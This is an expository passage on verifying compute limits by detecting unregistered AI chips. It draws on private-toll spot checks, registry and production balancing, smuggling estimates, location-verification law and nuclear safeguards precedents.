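In the escrow that Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed for nuclear warhead declarations, a state commits to its whole inventory and opens individual entries only when inspectors check them. The state can make a complete declaration before it trusts the other side enough to reveal its contents. Because it can't change the declaration later, a state that wants to hide warheads has to choose which ones to leave out before it knows where the inspectors will go.

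An inspector can also start from a secret list and check for the chips on it. The inspector names a random number between 1 and 100,000, and the list's keeper opens the entry at that position, with a membership proof that it is the right one. The operator then has to produce the chip.

Membership proofs can reveal a little about chips that nobody has inspected, because each proof includes the hash of a neighbouring entry. A manufacturer knows the public keys of the chips it sold and could guess the few remaining fields until a hash matched, which would show that the neighbouring chip belongs to this operator. The keeper can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

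### Spot checks on private road tolls

The same problem arises with road tolls that depend on where and when people drive. Drivers want to keep their trips private, but a driver who leaves out a trip pays less. *VPriv*, by Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, describes a system in which each driver first commits to a set of random tags (strings of digits). While driving, the car sends a server its time and location under these tags. At the end of the month, the server sets a price for each record, and the driver proves the total price of their records without revealing which ones are theirs.

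A driver who switches off the transponder on a toll road sends no records for that stretch, but the proof of the total is still valid. Popa and colleagues add random spot checks to catch this. A hidden camera or police car captures a licence plate, time and place, and the driver later has to show a record under one of the committed tags that roughly matches that time and place. The police start from a car on the road and look for it in the driver's records, just as an inspector picks a chip from the floor and looks for it in the list.

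A test of the idea used a year of location data from 27 vehicles, mostly in the Boston area, divided into 4,826 one-day trips. Twenty simulated police cars, placed at random among about 300 of the busiest road segments, saw around 90% of the trips. The drivers were professionals who spent many hours a day on the road, so the result may not apply to ordinary motorists.

Popa and colleagues also explain that spot checks deter a rational driver when the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught exceeds the toll the driver could avoid. An inspector who makes 20 picks a month has a 54% chance of catching the example operator each month, so by this reasoning a penalty of about twice the gain would be enough. But they warn that research on law enforcement suggests the probability of being caught must be substantial however large the penalty is.

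*PrETP*, by Balasch, Rial and colleagues, describes a later system that discloses even less. A box in the car divides each journey into segments and calculates the price of each. It sends the toll company the total price, with a commitment to each segment and its price. If a camera photographs the car, the box opens only the commitment for that segment. The company can add the commitments together to confirm that they match the total without opening the others.

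PrETP also illustrates a weakness of sampling. A driver could report every trip honestly and add one false segment with a large negative price. Spot checks would almost never expose it, because the car was never there. PrETP therefore requires a proof that each committed price is one the company charges. Random inspections of chips are likewise likely to find thousands of omissions but could easily miss a single enormous error, so the coverage proof still needs a range check on every reading.

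A third system, Milo, is designed to counter collusion between drivers. Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues point out in *The Phantom Tollbooth* that VPriv and PrETP both tell drivers where the cameras saw them. Drivers who shared this information could map the cameras within a few months and then pay only for the roads that had one. Milo uses a form of encryption that lets the authority check whether a driver paid for a particular place without revealing the place to the driver. The protection is incomplete because a driver accused of cheating has a right to see the photograph, and anyone can share the location of a camera they have spotted.

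Hiding the inspector's picks would not help, because a chip operator always sees which chips are picked and all its sites can share what they learn. With a fresh random draw for each visit, past picks would reveal nothing about future ones. An operator could easily evade an inspector who always started in the same hall.

Milo also fixes the number of questions the authority can ask, which limits its ability to track drivers by asking about places where it had no camera. An inspector could similarly misuse membership proofs by asking about keys from a manufacturer's records to find out which chips the operator owns. The keeper can refuse to answer unless the chip has signed the inspector's random number during the visit.

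### When customers do the checking

Cryptocurrency exchanges and banks leave it to their customers to check for omissions, as in the scheme that Falzon, Elkhiyaoui and colleagues present in *Short Privacy-Preserving Proofs of Liabilities*. An omission therefore goes unnoticed unless an omitted customer asks for proof.

*LPOR*, the 2026 proposal for exchanges, estimates the probability that at least one omitted customer notices. If each customer checks with probability p and the exchange has left out k customers, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives the results for an exchange that omits 100 of its 10 million customers.

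| Share of customers who check | Type of scheme | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Ordinary Merkle tree, low estimate | 1% |
| 0.1% | Ordinary Merkle tree, high estimate | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | *LPOR*, low estimate | 39% |
| 1% | *LPOR*, middle estimate | 63% |
| 5% | *LPOR*, high estimate | 99% |

The cryptography protecting the list of balances is the same in every row. The proposal aims to increase participation by publishing the debts as a plain table of anonymous amounts, so customers can look up their entries and add up the total without running cryptographic software.

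The *LPOR* formula measures the same kind of chance as the inspector's formula, but starts from the probability that each chip is checked. An inspector who makes 118 picks among 100,000 chips has a 0.118% chance of checking any given chip. With 3,859 unregistered chips in place of 100 omitted customers, the *LPOR* formula also gives a 99% chance of finding at least one.

The participation rates are unmeasured assumptions, however, and the proposal includes no test of whether a simpler table would lead 50 or 500 times as many people to check. The difference between 1% and 99% in the results comes entirely from these rates.

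The formula also assumes that the omitted customers are as likely to check as everyone else. Suppose a tenth of the customers are active traders, half of whom check, while the rest check at a rate of 0.01%. The average is still about 5%, so the table would give a 99% chance of detection. But an exchange that omitted 100 inactive customers would have only a 1% chance of getting caught. It could identify them from its login records, and private deals with customers weaken these schemes further. An inspector who draws chips by random number gives every chip in the building the same chance of selection, so the operator cannot use its records to find chips that are less likely to be inspected.

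## How could chips that never entered the records be found?

A coverage proof gives a regulator no information about unregistered chips. Random inspections can expose some of them, but not those at an unknown site, and they usually miss a chip that uses a copy of a registered chip's key.

### Copied keys

If the operator extracted the private keys of 3,859 idle registered chips and used them to answer for busy unregistered chips in the same halls, an inspector would notice only after picking two chips that share a key. The inspector would need about 3,450 random picks for a 99% chance of this, compared with 118 if the unregistered chips didn't use registered chips' keys.

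Counting the chips is a better test because copying keys would change neither the 100,000 chips in the halls nor the 96,141 entries in the registry. If the operator removed the idle chips, the two numbers would match again, and the only remaining evidence would be physical signs of tampering.

Copied keys would also help someone run chips at a secret site. If chips needed permits to run, a hidden chip with a copy of a registered chip's key could use that chip's permit, so a permit requirement is only as reliable as the protection of the keys.

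### Balancing the registry against production

A regulator that cannot find a hidden building can still work out that chips are missing. The number of chips a country has made or imported, minus those exported, scrapped or still in stock, should equal the number registered.

Suppose a country's factories have made 2,000,000 chips. Its records show 1,400,000 exported, 40,000 scrapped and 60,000 in stock, so operators should have registered 500,000. The registries list 496,141, which leaves a gap of 3,859. What the regulator can conclude from this gap, if anything, depends on the errors in the other figures. The table gives an assumed typical error for each of them, with the registry count taken as exact.

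| Figure | Number of chips | Typical error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| Exported | 1,400,000 | 1% | 14,000 |
| Scrapped | 40,000 | 25% | 10,000 |
| In stock | 60,000 | 5% | 3,000 |

If the errors are independent, the regulator combines them by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives about 20,100 chips. To limit false alarms to one in 20, it should investigate only gaps larger than 1.645 times this figure, or about 33,100 chips. Random errors can hide part of a real gap, so a gap must reach about 66,200 chips before the regulator has a 95% chance of noticing it. At full speed, that many chips could perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations a month, well over the example limit. If 3,859 chips were missing, the regulator would investigate 7% of the time, compared with 5% if none were missing.

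To reliably notice 3,859 missing chips, the regulator would need a combined error below about 1,170 chips, or 0.06% of production. Better export figures alone would not achieve this. Even if they were exact, errors in the other three figures would prevent the regulator from reliably noticing a gap smaller than about 47,600 chips.

The regulator can avoid adding up these errors by comparing lists of identifiers instead of totals. Each of the 2,000,000 identifiers from the factories should appear in exactly one place: an export record, a scrap record, a stock list or a domestic registry. If an identifier is missing from all of them, the regulator knows which chip is unaccounted for and who its last known holder was, and a mistake about one chip does not obscure the others. A set-equality argument could allow this comparison without revealing any company's list to the others.

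The lists can still be false. A company could record chips as exported and keep them, so the receiving country has to confirm that they arrived. It could also record working chips as scrapped, so a witness should confirm their destruction.

The regulator should take the production figure at the final test, where each chip can receive its key. Counting silicon wafers earlier in the process is less accurate, because some of the roughly 60 H100-sized chips on each wafer are faulty. At a yield of 70%, making 2,000,000 chips takes about 47,600 wafers. If the true yield were 72%, the same wafers would produce about 57,000 more chips than the regulator expected.

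### Following chips from the factory

Production is a good place to start, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 plants that matter for AI chips. It recommends tracking chips from these plants rather than searching for data centres. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some of those are sensitive government sites that a state would be reluctant to open.

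Memory suppliers could provide a check on chipmakers' figures. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor in an AI chip, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of it. If a chipmaker reported 1,000,000 such chips but had bought 8,400,000 stacks, it would have to account for the extra 400,000, enough for 50,000 more chips. Some of those stacks would be spoiled or spare.

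Shavit proposed a directory that would record the owner of every AI chip. An international group of governments would monitor each chip factory and detect new factories by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chips are cut and packaged at many more sites, so each company would have to account for the wafers and chips it received, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's unique number to that owner, who would report any later sale or damage. Shavit would exempt the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

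The directory cannot account for chips sold before tracking began. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to find them. Those chips determine the smallest training run that the scheme can detect.

Researchers can estimate production without the factories' help, but only roughly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, divides Nvidia's reported revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million GPUs from its Hopper generation of data-centre chips, which includes the H100, and 3 million from its Blackwell generation. A 5% error in such an estimate would be 350,000 chips. The estimate could therefore show that a manufacturer had left out a whole product line, but not that one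 operator had hidden a few thousand chips. Any estimate also has to include other designers' chips, such as Google's TPU, an AI chip that Broadcom helps to supply. Epoch AI put TPU shipments at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How many chips escape present controls

Smuggling to China gives the best available evidence of how many chips can escape official notice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to a median of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is about 75 times the 3,859 chips that the example operator needs to hide.

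Epoch AI combined two estimates of the same quantity:

- The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equal to almost 300,000 H100s were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this for false or overstated allegations, then increased it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The median is about 530,000.
- The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that bypass dealers. The median is about 700,000.

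The largest uncertainty is the share of diverted chips that investigators and journalists discover, which no one has measured. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a total equal to 452,000 H100s through 2025. The three estimates support each other less than they seem to, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

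The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when US authorities indicted several people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Epoch AI summarises the allegation as a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that redirected them to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 and suggests most of the rest did too. The 2025 cases were smaller, involving about 1,600 H100s (ALX Solutions), 400 older A100s (Janford Realtor) and 1,776 H100s (Hao Global, which ended in a plea deal).

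Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is an example of a gap in the balance. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

Most of these chips did enter a record, because the manufacturer knew the first buyer, but regulators lost track of them afterwards. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export.

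A registry that began at the factory would treat a diverted chip as a silent chip belonging to its last recorded holder. Under the rule that counts silent chips at their maximum, 50,000 missing chips as fast as those in the example would add 1.296 × 10^26 operations a month to the holder's total. That alone would put the holder over the limit, so it would have a strong reason to keep track of its chips.

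### Location checks in US law and Nvidia's software

Regulators could track exported chips by making them report their location. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes software-only versions of this check as feasible and fairly cheap, and recommends combining them with a central chip registry. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, so a chip in a hidden building across town from a declared one would pass the check.

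The US Congress was close to requiring such checks in December 2026. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

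The Act may not lead to ping-based checks, because the version that a House committee approved in March also accepts "periodic on-site audits". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this version does not require the audits to be random or at very short notice. It also gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

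A BIS rule released on 16 November 2026 would produce more records about who owns and uses chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would make it possible to compare the two figures.

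Nvidia has begun to collect similar information. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software runs on each server and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. On Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company plans physical checks after delivery but has announced no penalties.

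Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Its larger limitation for finding unrecorded chips is that it reports only on servers where an operator has installed it, and an operator with a hidden building would not install it there. A missing report is useful only to someone who already knows which chips should be reporting.

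*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip, even after several sales, and that inspectors follow up suspicious results from location checks. It predicts that these checks will generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. A body that kept such a record would already have much of what a chip registry needs. However, the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not help find an American operator's undeclared building in the United States.

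### Power, heat, traffic and people

Several thousand hidden chips use too little power to stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. At that rate, the example operator's 3,859 hidden chips would need about 4.6 megawatts. According to the same report, around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts, and a state could also use a naval reactor. With newer chips, work per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the same computation will become steadily harder to find by its power use.

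Power records are more useful for a building the regulator already knows about. Putting the hidden chips in the operator's declared halls would raise the building's maximum power use by about 4%. The regulator could notice the increase if it knew how hard the registered chips were working, but a zero-knowledge proof conceals that. A power reading far above what the declared chips could draw would still be a reason to inspect.

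Measuring a building's heat reveals little more than measuring its electricity use, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. A thermal camera would show a warm building, as it would for an ordinary data centre or factory. Liquid cooling equipment might be more distinctive, but some H100s use air cooling and, according to *Mechanisms*, a state could probably disguise the equipment.

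Network traffic could expose hidden chips that work together with declared ones. If the operator trained one model across a declared site and a hidden one, the chips would have to exchange data, and monitoring equipment on the declared site's cables could record that traffic. A hidden site that worked on its own would produce no such traffic, and the operator could carry the training data in and the finished model out on storage drives.

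People who work at the hidden site are a more promising source of information. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple and ready to use, though of unclear effectiveness. If 50 people knew about the building and each independently had an assumed 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With 10 people, it would be 18%.

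The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The act would not reward a report about unregistered chips that never left the country, unless another law made failing to register them an export violation.

Intelligence agencies can combine many of these signals without the operator's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find it hard to verify an agency's claims. An agency may also withhold its evidence to protect its sources. A treaty body could use such a claim to decide where to send inspectors, then rely on what the inspectors find.

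### Why recent designs leave hidden chips out

Some technical proposals cover only the clusters an operator has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and check it against the work the operator declared. The paper describes preventing undeclared compute as "fully outside of the scope".

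Their reason is that they address a different part of the problem, showing that a known cluster did no undeclared work. The device has to sit on every cable into the building, and guards or cameras have to make sure that no other connection exists. Nobody can arrange either for a building they have not found. Searching for such a building requires trade records, rights of entry and intelligence, which better network equipment cannot replace.

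This division of work is sensible, but it makes the search for hidden chips easy to neglect, because no device will do that search. Shavit's scheme, by contrast, includes supply chain monitoring as one of its three parts.

### Completeness in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the same problem with nuclear material. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks the declarations. It can test whether a declaration is correct by visiting the declared sites and measuring what is there. To test whether it is complete, the agency has to look for material and factories that the state has not declared. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on whether declarations were correct.

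Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared reactor fuel was in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the agency much wider rights of access. Its inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly with calutrons, magnetic separators that most countries had long abandoned. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had been visiting for years, in buildings that their routine inspections did not cover. Iraq was like the operator that registers 96,141 chips truthfully and hides the rest.

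South Africa's case more closely resembles comparing the number of chips made with the number registered. It had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in July 1991. The IAEA then had to determine whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors used years of operating records to estimate how much a pilot plant had produced, and compared this with the declared stock. At first the figures did not match, partly because nobody had measured precisely how much uranium went into the waste. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme, and the government gave inspectors access to its records and former staff. Later that year, the agency reported finding no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

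South Africa had one main plant to account for and wanted the agency to believe its account. An operator that had hidden chips would have no reason to help, so the regulator would have to resolve errors in the production balance without the operator's records. Iraq's programme was discovered only after a war, and no one would want to rely on war to enforce a compute limit.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can join to give nuclear inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect the tiny particles of uranium that enrichment leaves behind, even long afterwards. Chips leave no such trace. Their power use and heat look like those of any other computer, and a room that held 3,859 of them last month may show no sign of it. The chip regulator has an advantage at the start of the supply chain, where it has fewer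 than 20 factories to watch.
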